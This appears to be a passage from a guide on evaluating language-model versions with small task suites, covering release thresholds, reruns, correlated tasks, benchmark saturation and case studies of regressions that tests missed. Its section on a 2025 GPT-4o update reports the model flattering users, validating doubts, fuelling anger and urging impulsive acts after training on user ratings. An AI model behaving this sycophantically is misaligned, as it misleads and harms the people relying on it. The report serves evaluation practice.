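Kübler and colleagues also reran the smaller model in four ways that should have made no difference, such as repeating the same command or using another type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its results changed anyway. On thirty tasks, that is about one changed result every one to three runs, so a team can expect to lose a task now and then even when the model hasn't changed.

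They recommend dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change, because those add cost without helping to detect a decline. On MMLU-Pro, almost half of the questions gave the same result in ten slightly randomized runs. Without them, the test kept 86% to 89% of the changed results in two of the cheaper versions. The advice suits someone comparing many slightly altered copies of a model, but the shop still needs its easy tasks to catch outright breakage.

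With thirty tasks, the paired test can reliably detect only a large decline. Suppose the old version passes every task and the team tests only for a decline, so the test needs five losses to detect one. If the new version's pass rate is 90%, the test detects the decline 18% of the time. It reaches 80% power only when the pass rate falls to about 79%.

Choosing the best of several prompts is harder still. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets and tested them on 120 tickets. When he drew 20 of those tickets at random, the highest-scoring prompt was not the best one 43% of the time. Evalstats could rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of draws of 20 tickets, compared with 97% of draws of 80.

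### A release rule for the 30-task suite

A significance test is a poor release rule for a small suite because a version counts as unchanged until the evidence is strong. With this rule, the shop would release a version that failed four tasks the old one passed and passed none that the old one failed. A release rule has to limit the risk of both blocking a good version and releasing a bad one.

Suppose the rule is to block the release if two or more of the thirty tasks fail. If the true pass rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of a block is

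1 − p³⁰ − 30 p²⁹ (1 − p)

The subtracted terms are the probabilities of no failures and of exactly one. The table also shows what happens when the threshold moves.

| True pass rate | Blocked at 1 or more failures | At 2 or more | At 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 98% | 45% | 12% | 2% |
| 95% | 79% | 45% | 19% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% | 59% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Requiring a perfect score blocks almost half of all versions with a 98% pass rate, for the same reason that pass^k falls so quickly as k grows. Allowing two failures fixes that but lets through four in ten versions with a 90% pass rate. Allowing one failure is a reasonable compromise, but it lets through slightly more than half of versions with a 95% pass rate, so a 3-point drop from 98% would more likely than not go undetected. Anthropic missed a drop of about that size before a release.

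The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does and how common bad versions are. Wrongly blocking a release might take the shop an afternoon of reading logs, while releasing a bad version could lead to hundreds of wrong refunds. If one candidate in ten has a pass rate of 90% and the rest have 98%, only about 2% of the versions the middle rule releases are bad. But 57% of the versions it blocks are good, so the team should treat a block as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault.

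Only more tasks reduce both errors at once. With 100 tasks, a rule that blocks release at six or more failures would stop 1.5% of versions with a 98% pass rate and 94% of those with a 90% pass rate. It would still stop only 38% of those with a 95% pass rate. One run would cost about $123.

The table assumes that every task has the same pass rate, which is rarely true. In the regression suite from the section on choosing tasks, twenty tasks almost never fail and ten pass about 95% of the time. If the twenty never fail, the middle rule will block an unchanged version about 9% of the time. The team can check this by running the current version several times and counting how often the rule would have blocked it.

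### Reruns and vetoes

Reruns can weaken a release rule without anyone noticing. If the team reruns the whole suite after a block and releases the version if the second run passes, the chance of blocking a version with a 98% pass rate falls from 12% to 1.5%. For a 90% version it falls from 82% to 67%. If the team keeps trying for up to three runs, 46% of the 90% versions will get through. (These figures assume that each run's failures are independent of the last.)

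Rerunning only the failed tasks can make a release rule much worse at catching erratic versions, even though it seems more careful. If the rule counts a task as failed only when it fails twice in a row, a version that fails any task one time in ten will fail a given task twice only one time in a hundred. The rule will block that version just 4% of the time, although once released it will make mistakes with one customer in ten.

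The team should let a rerun replace the original attempt only if the harness or the machine crashed. Other reruns are useful for finding out what went wrong, but the first failure should still count. If the team wants those reruns to affect the decision, it has to write them into the rule beforehand and include them when calculating the error rates.

The same problem arises when a team keeps adding tasks until the result looks clear. Ordinary statistical tests lose their error guarantee if somebody uses the results so far to decide when to stop. Some tests allow for this but need more data, about 2.15 times as much in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro.

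Vetoes raise the false-alarm rate. If the shop runs a separate significance test for coding, tool use and instruction following, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and lets any of them stop the release, the combined rate is 14%. Kübler and colleagues accept a similar increase by flagging a model if any of their three tests does. They can guarantee only that the combined rate stays below 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

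The trade-off is more favourable when the release rule uses failure counts instead of statistical tests. An example is the choice between a rule that blocks a release at three failures in total and one that blocks it at two failures in any group of ten.

| True pass rates | Blocked at 3 or more in total | Blocked at 2 or more in any group |
|---|---|---|
| 98% in every group | 2% | 5% |
| 90% in every group | 59% | 60% |
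| 99% in coding and tool use, 70% in instruction following | 66% | 85% |

The group rule is better at catching a version that has become bad at one kind of work, but it produces a few more false alarms. If the three kinds of problem matter equally and the same team fixes them all, the simpler total may be good enough.

### Related tasks and repeated attempts

The calculations so far treat the thirty results as thirty separate pieces of evidence. But the shop's ten tool-use tasks, as noted earlier, tend to fail together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if results in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For groups of m tasks, the number of results has to be divided by the design effect:

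design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With ten tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the ten tasks count for about 2.7 independent ones.

Even a weak correlation between questions in the same group matters when the group is large. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions into 14 subjects, with about 859 questions in each. One pair of models differed by 6.6 points, and the correlation within subjects was only 0.036. If the questions were unrelated, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. But much of the gap came from a few subjects, so accounting for subject raised the number of questions needed to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

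A small suite has too few groups of related tasks to estimate the correlation within them well. Bowyer and colleagues simulated related questions and found that the usual correction to the textbook interval still failed with small samples. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage, and the simulated data came from that same model. The shop can do more by choosing tasks that are less related, for example by replacing several of its return tasks with exchanges, address changes and questions about stock.

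Repeated attempts at one task are also related, since a hard task stays hard on every attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the luck of which tasks are in the suite from the luck of how each attempt turns out. For N tasks with k attempts each, the variance of the average pass rate is

(variance between tasks)/N + (variance between attempts)/(N × k)

More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose a model always passes half of the shop's task types and passes the other half 80% of the time. The average pass rate is 90%, the variance between tasks is 0.01 and the variance between attempts is 0.08.

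| Attempts | Standard error of the pass rate |
|---|---|
| One at each of 30 tasks | 5.5 points |
| Ten at each of 30 tasks | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited attempts at 30 tasks | 1.8 points |
| One at each of 300 tasks | 1.7 points |

Here, 300 attempts at thirty tasks give about as much information as single attempts at 150 different tasks. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, the 300 attempts would give no more information than one attempt at each of the thirty. So 300 passes in a row on the same thirty tasks don't rule out a 1% failure rate across the shop's work.

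Repeating attempts helps more when comparing two similar models, because the effect of which tasks were chosen largely cancels out. Wang found that random variation between attempts usually made up most of the remaining noise. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points for separate single runs, 8 points when comparing problem by problem, and 2 to 4 points when also averaging over many attempts.

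Chance in the selection of tasks doesn't matter if the team cares only about those tasks. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions. A regression suite is partly like this, because the shop wants the gift-card refund to work whether or not that task represents any others. If the team only wants to know whether the new version still does these thirty things, 300 passes are as strong evidence as the number suggests.

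### When the team needs no statistics

Many of the failures that a small suite catches are so large that no significance test is needed. The faulty vLLM deployment described earlier would have failed about eight of ten simple tool-use tasks, which is enough to stop a release. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between open models, every gap above 5 points was large enough to detect, but those benchmarks had far more than thirty tasks.

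A team also doesn't need a pass rate when a single failure is unacceptable. In Anthropic's insurer example, one log line was enough to block the change, because it proved that the new configuration can leak personal data. The insurer could decide without knowing how often it does so.

A pass on the same task proves much less. If the leak happened in one attempt out of five, a single attempt would miss it 80% of the time, and the team would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Money for repeated attempts is therefore best spent on the few tasks that can block a release alone.

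The shop could name three such tasks, covering refunds to the wrong card, access to another person's order and deletion of existing tests. It would then block a release if any of the three fails or if two or more of the other 27 fail. This rule is only slightly stricter than the original. With one attempt at each task, it blocks 15% of versions with a true pass rate of 98%, 48% of those at 95% and 83% of those at 90%.

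## What to do when every model passes

If the old and new versions both pass all thirty of the shop's tasks, the release rule allows the new version to be released, but the team can't tell which version is better. By the interval given earlier, their true pass rates could still differ by almost nine points in either direction. The team's next step depends on why the scores match. The tasks may have become too easy, or the models may all be failing the same few hard or faulty ones.

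### An index of saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to separate statistically. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a saturation index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard.

1. Take the highest score, s₁, and the fifth-highest, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them. The formula is the usual one, except that the square root of the number of tasks, √n, replaces n:

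   SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

3. Divide the gap by this error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
4. Calculate the index: exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five scores are equal, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues call values of at least 0.7 high and values of at least 0.9 very high.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its top and fifth scores are 98% and 96%. The effective sample size is 10, the standard error is 7.6 points, R is 0.26 and the index is 0.93, which is very high. If the formula uses all 100 tasks instead, the standard error is 2.4 points, R is 0.83 and the index is 0.50, which is moderate.

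Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the full sample size, they argue, the largest benchmarks would get tiny errors and look unsaturated almost automatically. This reason is practical, with no statistical theory behind it, and the choice greatly affects the index. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index was 0.92. With the full sample size, the index would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation.

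The paper's own sensitivity analysis confirms the problem. With the full sample size, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, out of five. When the first score was compared with the third instead of the fifth, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 between the versions, and most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but its category labels depend heavily on a setting that could easily have been different.

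A low index also doesn't mean that the top models can be told apart. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for significance, gives an index of 0.02. With any higher index, including the 0.14 for MATH-500, the gap could well be due to chance.

The square root makes the index especially unsuitable for a suite as small as the shop's. If one model passed all 30 tasks and another passed 18, the gap would be 1.91 of the enlarged standard errors, just short of significance. But if both models ran the same tasks, the second failed 12 that the first passed, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0005. A team with its own results would do better to compare them task by task than to use the index, which suits people who have only a leaderboard.

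### What a survey of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them taken from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. Using the full sample size could have lowered the count but not raised it, because a larger sample reduces the index whenever the scores differ.

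Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share with a high saturation index was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those older than 60 months. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the index is calculated so that more tasks lower it even if every score stays the same.

The survey also compared benchmarks by how they were built. In several of these comparisons, a group may look more durable only because its benchmarks are newer.

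| Property | Benchmarks | Result | Is age a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the test data | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference | No |
| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference | Unclear: the paper lists it as confounded by age but found no significant age difference |
| Templates | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference | No |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated | Yes: 48.9 months old on average, against 32.9 |
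| Known faults | 40 with, 20 without | Faulty ones more saturated | Yes: 51.5 months, against 30.9 |
| Authors of the tasks | Experts, crowdworkers, programs or models | Expert-written less saturated | Yes, though the difference also appeared at similar ages |

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping test data private does not prevent saturation. The conclusion rests on only four private benchmarks, which is weak evidence, but it is plausible because a task can become easy without anyone leaking it. Memorized answers have helped some models on SWE-bench Verified, and privacy protects against that, so the shop should keep its suite private even if doing so doesn't make the suite last longer.

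The evidence for expert-written tasks is a little better. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract grid puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard were still unsaturated after years of exposure. But this may be because experts write harder tasks, in which case equally hard tasks written by anyone else would last just as long.

### Saturation and stagnation

The formula uses the best score so far as the maximum, so it doesn't measure how close the models are to a perfect score. If the top and fifth models in the 100-task example scored 50% and 48%, the index would be 0.99, higher than for 98% and 96%. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models score alike below the ceiling. Their example is LiveBench, a benchmark that its maintainers regularly update with new questions. Its top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at about 79%, and its index was 0.99.

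Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A team that had discarded the test during the plateau would have lost it just as it became useful again.

Scores on some benchmarks may plateau permanently below the maximum. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the same index to compare benchmarks by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one were highly saturated. Majumdar suggests that no model can reach a perfect score in writing because the right answer depends partly on the reader's taste, which the prompt doesn't contain. Unreliable judges or faulty checks could produce the same pattern. On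 SWE-bench Verified, flawed tasks alone could have limited scores to about 84%.

The shop can look for the cause in its own results. Suppose five models each pass 27 of the 30 tasks. If they all fail the same three, the shop should read those attempts. If the checks are faulty, 27 is the real ceiling and the suite is saturated. If the checks are sound, those three tasks are the most valuable in the suite, because a better model might pass them. If each model fails a different three, the failures are probably occasional slips, and repeating the tasks will reveal more than adding new ones.

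### Choosing a response

Once the team knows that the tasks really are too easy, it has several options, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tasks as a regression suite | Customers still depend on what they test | More tasks cause more false alarms |
| Retire them | The product has changed, or another task covers the same thing | Old and new results are no longer comparable |
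| Write harder tasks | The team has to choose between strong models | Writing and checking them takes skilled people's time |
| Make existing tasks harder | The team needs harder tasks quickly, and the change resembles real use | The altered task may test a different skill |
| Record cost, time and steps | Both versions pass, and either would be acceptable | A cheaper version may be worse at harder work |

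By default, a product team should keep the tasks that every model passes. Anthropic describes such tasks as "graduating" from a capability suite. They once tested whether a model could do something at all, and now they test whether it still does so reliably. As these tasks accumulate, the team has to adjust its release rule. If a version passes each task 99% of the time, a rule that blocks at two failures will wrongly block it in 4% of runs with thirty tasks and 12% with sixty. Raising the threshold to three failures lowers the sixty-task figure to about 2%.

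Developers of leading models have largely stopped reporting some older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores for MMLU or MATH-500. Indian models do best on those benchmarks, so anyone comparing them with leading models has lost a common measure. The paper also cautions that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may leave a test out because of cost or marketing.

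Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for retirement when designing a benchmark. The shop should base its conditions on its product. If the shop stops offering payment by instalments, the team can drop the instalment task. A long run of passes is no reason to drop a task that protects customers, but it can justify dropping one of five nearly identical return tasks, particularly if each run costs money. The team should still keep the files for dropped tasks, because it may later want to compare an old version with a new one.

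One option is to write a harder test. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making a new benchmark hard enough that leading models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also reports a more extreme idea from Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, which is to make the questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good.

This advice suits a public benchmark that has to last for years, but it is wrong for a team that needs an answer this week. On thirty tasks that the current version passes 5% of the time, it would average 1.5 passes, and a version one unit of ability better would average 3.8. That difference is about as large as the typical variation due to chance. On the mix of medium and hard tasks recommended earlier for the shop's capability suite, the same improvement added about seven passes. A few nearly impossible tasks are still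 worth keeping for later models, provided a person has solved them.

Hard tasks are expensive to write, partly because the writers must know the subject as well as the models do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the writers must also predict what will stay difficult and find questions with verifiable answers, in fields where experts may disagree. The shop has an easier job because its own clerks decide how a return should be handled. It can combine requirements that its customers combine, such as a partial return on an order paid with a gift card and a credit card, followed by a change of address for the replacement.

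Longer tasks can also reveal improvements that short ones don't. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a company that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests had the model write code in a single response, while its gains were on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model works as an agent, and these showed its progress much more clearly.

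When every model passes, the harness can still record the number of turns and tool calls, the amount of text the model reads and writes, the response time and the cost. These measurements don't have a ceiling. Suppose an old and a new version of a model both pass all thirty tasks, but the new one is cheaper on 21 and more expensive on nine. If neither version tended to be cheaper, a split at least that uneven would occur only 4% of the time. Thirty tasks can therefore be enough to establish a difference in cost when they can't establish one in ability.

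The team should compare cost only on tasks that both versions pass, because an attempt that gives up early costs little. It should also read a few of the cheapest attempts to check whether they saved money by skipping the returns policy. If the shop cares more about reliability than cost, the consistency measures described earlier can distinguish versions that tie on single attempts.

### Garbling: the same questions, harder to read

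A team can make its existing tasks harder by corrupting their text instead of writing new ones. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025; first posted in 2024) describes an early, simple method that replaces each character in a passage at random with probability p, while the question and answers stay readable. Raising p turns one test into a series of harder ones, and plotting the score against p gives a curve for each model.

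Bradley took 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the answer appears in a short passage, and had GPT-4o add two wrong answers to each. Many could be answered without the passage, from general knowledge or by elimination. To remove them, he gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the questions alone and kept only the 1,027 that both got wrong.

Bradley then tested twelve models. With the passages intact, they scored near the ceiling and many were hard to tell apart. At a garbling rate of 0.3, which leaves only about one five-letter word in six undamaged, their scores had largely separated. He found rates between 0.3 and 0.4 the most informative.

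How the questions were selected affected the results. At a garbling rate of 0.6, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below the other models, although they had been among the better ones at lower rates. The test consisted of questions that GPT-4o and one of those Gemini versions had got wrong without the passage, and heavy garbling effectively removed the passage.

A more serious problem is that garbling may not separate models by the ability that the original test measured. A model has to reconstruct the garbled text, then answer from incomplete information. At a garbling rate of 0.4, o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, ranked below Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without that training. o3-mini may be worse at reading comprehension, or it may just be poor at restoring damaged text.

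The shop can alter its return tasks to include problems found in its customers' messages, such as misspelled product names, missing order numbers and requests buried in long complaints. These changes are more realistic than making a third of the characters random. Somebody then has to check that the expected result is still correct. If a message no longer makes clear which of two kettles the customer means, the model should ask, and a check that expects an immediate refund would wrongly fail a model that does.

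### Estimating ability from correct attempts

Two models that pass the same task may have solved it differently. One may read the right file and fix the bug at once, while the other guesses wrong six times before it succeeds. The transcript, the complete record of an attempt, shows these differences, but the score does not. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether transcripts of successful attempts at easy tasks can predict how well a model will do on harder ones.

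The researchers simulated saturation with older models and benchmarks. They grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group as the reference for predicting the next. Their main test had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with seven or eight reference models for each half-year. Most of the analysis used models that anyone can download, because their reasoning is visible.

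The tasks came from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models all passed it. The rest formed the hard set, which the researchers used to measure each model's true ability with item response theory. The prediction methods received only correct transcripts, from at most 100 easy tasks per field, so they could not use the pass rate.

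The baseline for comparison was a guess that every new model had the average ability of the reference models. The researchers compared it with four methods:

- **Text features:** a formula based on properties such as the length of the transcript, the number of tool calls and how often the model expresses doubt.
- **Embeddings:** a formula based on a list of numbers that another model produces to represent the transcript's content.
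- **Absolute scoring:** a judge model reads one transcript and rates the capability of its author from 1 to 10.
- **Pairwise judging:** a judge model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges can favour the first or second position.

Pairwise judging needs a way to convert preferences into ability. The researchers first had the judge compare reference models, whose abilities they knew, and fitted a sensitivity k for each benchmark:

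log((wins + 1) / (losses + 1)) ≈ k × (difference in ability)

Suppose k is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model over a reference model in 30 of 40 comparisons. The left side is log(31/11), or 1.04, so the estimated difference in ability is 1.04/0.8, or 1.3. If the reference model has an ability of 1.0, the new model's estimate is 2.3. The final prediction combines such estimates across reference models and benchmarks, and pulls them slightly towards the reference average.

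The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, so smaller numbers are better.

| Field | Pairwise judging | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.26 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.39 |
| Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| Science | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
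| All four | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging cut the error to 0.26, while the baseline's was 5.3 times as large. Its predictions were typically off by about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. The other three methods also had lower average errors than the baseline, but only pairwise judging beat it overall in a test that also penalized unstable predictions. In individual fields, pairwise judging beat the baseline on that test only in coding and cybersecurity.

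The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are on average no better than those of the previous half-year. A forecast that added the usual half-yearly improvement would be harder to beat. Still, the judge had no release dates or scores, and the coding result is strong.

#### Which parts of a transcript matter

To find out where in the transcripts the information was, the researchers removed one part of each and repeated the pairwise judging on fewer tasks.

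| Removed | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tool calls and their results | None present | None present | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Removing the reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in every field except mathematics, where the increase was not significant. Removing the tool calls quadrupled the error in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding, even though tool calls make up about half of the transcripts in both fields. Removing the models' ordinary messages made little difference in any field.

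In coding, the method beat the baseline for all six commercial models that the researchers tried, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with the models' reasoning hidden. Hidden reasoning, which is common among commercial models, should nevertheless make the method less useful.

#### Where the method fails

The clearest failure was in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The reference models and judges dated from late 2024 and were not reasoning models. In mathematics, the judges' ability estimates for the five new reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a mean squared error of 6.20. The error was 0.24 for the three conventional models released in the same half-year. Hiding the reasoning reduced the reasoning models' error to 3.37, but the change was not statistically significant, so the unfamiliar text was probably not the whole problem.

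Pairwise judging did poorly in other half-years too. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten tests going back to early 2024. The method also depends on recent reference models. When the researchers used 2023 models to predict the science ability of early-2026 models, the error was 10.39, compared with 0.25 when they used models from late 2025.

The method also gets weaker when every model passes. In the main test, a task counted as easy if the three strongest reference models passed it, so weaker models had failed some of these tasks. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every reference and target model had passed, the method's error across all fields rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. It stayed low in coding, at 19%, but reached 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, where the method was now worse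 than the baseline. Short answers to easy science questions may give a judge too little to compare.

A judge's verdict can be shallow. In one published example, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system, one briefly and the other with a derivation. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed its false claim that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1. A judge that rewards long explanations could favour a wordy model over a better one. However, length alone can't explain the main result, because the text features included length and predicted much less accurately.

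#### What a small team could use

The shop can't reproduce the full method, which requires a group of reference models with known abilities on harder tasks. A team that has those harder tasks can run the new version on them directly. Pairwise judging of the study's full set of tasks cost $55 to $105 per half-year, but judging a tenth of them, for about $6, was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

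Pairwise comparison is easy to add to a pass/fail suite. For each task that both versions pass, the harness gives a judge the two transcripts in both orders and counts a win only if the judge picks the same version each time. The coding and tool-use tasks suit this best because their transcripts are long enough to differ. If 20 tasks produce a winner and the new version wins 15 of them, the p-value is 0.04.

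That p-value only shows that the judge has a consistent preference, which might be for longer transcripts. The team should first try the judge on the weak model and the current version from the pilot, using tasks that both passed. If the judge doesn't clearly prefer the current version there, its preference between two strong versions is weak evidence. Even if it does, the result is better used to pick transcripts for a person to read than to decide a release. If the new version is the shop's first reasoning model, the team should skip the judge and write harder tasks, because judges in the study were most wrong about that kind of change.

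## Failures that a passing suite does not show

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made Claude Code, its coding agent, worse for some users. All three passed the company's testing, which is far more thorough than the shop's could be. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains how the testing missed the problems.

### Three changes to Claude Code

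The first change lowered the default amount of effort that Claude Code's model puts into reasoning. More effort usually gives better results but takes longer, and at high effort Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default on March 4. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and the company restored the old default on April 7.

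Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* gives an idea of the size of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model passed 65.4% of attempts at maximum effort and 61.1% at medium effort, where it wrote 23% less. On thirty tasks, that gap is 1.3 passes. Claude Code's users probably lost less, because their default had been high effort, one step below the maximum. Whether a shorter wait is worth the loss depends on users' preferences, which coding tasks can't measure.

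The second change, which Anthropic released on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. The change should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

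The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic staff's daily use of Claude Code. Most software tests probably never leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

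The shop's suite has the same gap. Each return task finishes in a few minutes, so 3,000 attempts would be no more likely to reveal this bug than thirty. Someone has to think of testing a long pause, but the test doesn't need a language model. The harness can set the clock forward two hours in the middle of a saved conversation, add three more turns with prepared replies, and check that the third request still contains the reasoning from the first.

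The third change was one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating users' complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that this line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

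A 3% drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, although that is less likely because it appeared with two models. Anthropic removed the line without waiting for stronger evidence, which was sensible because doing so took little effort. The shop's thirty tasks would more likely than not have failed to show a drop of that size.

The changes were also hard to diagnose because they overlapped and affected different users at different times. Together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems.

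Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Any change that might reduce the quality of the model's work will go through a soak period (a trial run before wider release), a broader suite and a gradual rollout. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code, because Opus 4.7 found the idle-session bug when it had that access.

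These measures suit the bug and the prompt line well. They would have helped less with the effort setting, since a broader suite might only have confirmed the small loss that Anthropic had already accepted. Anthropic changed its decision because users objected.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

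OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released the new version of its model. Results were generally good on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

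OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not yet led to a release test. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine. If they usually do, blocking every update they doubt would stop nearly all releases.

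A vague doubt is more useful when turned into a task. The testers could have picked out the conversations that felt wrong, and colleagues could have written similar ones to try on both versions. The shop could write a task in which a customer insists that an employee promised her a refund after the deadline, but the order record contains no such promise. A model that defers too readily to customers will issue the refund, and a database check will catch it.

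The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked. The update had introduced training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating, so a model that learns to please people will do well on both. OpenAI's early assessment was that this training, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

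OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B results are good. It also plans an early trial with volunteers for some updates.

### Gains that a suite misses

A suite can also fail to show an improvement, as Qodo's single-response tests did with Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer jobs. Anthropic reports this about its own model without figures, so its account is weak evidence of how large the gains were. *Opus 4.8 benchmark results for AI code review and code generation*, from CodeRabbit, reports a similar pattern with a later model. Opus 4.8 was about level with some of CodeRabbit's existing tuned combinations of models in the company's standard code-review tests, but it was ahead in long sessions as a coding agent.

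Long tasks can magnify a small difference between models. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 97% of the time and another 99%, and any mistake fails the task. With one-step tasks, telling the models apart takes about 765 tasks per model, as calculated earlier. With thirty-step tasks, the models succeed 40% and 74% of the time, and about thirty tasks per model are enough. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so the gap will often be smaller.

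Realistic work can also fail to show that a new model is better. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) describes two days of programming with a preview of Opus 4.5, which did most of the work on changes to 39 files. When the preview expired, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded only that his work had not been able to show a difference between the models, not that they were equally good.

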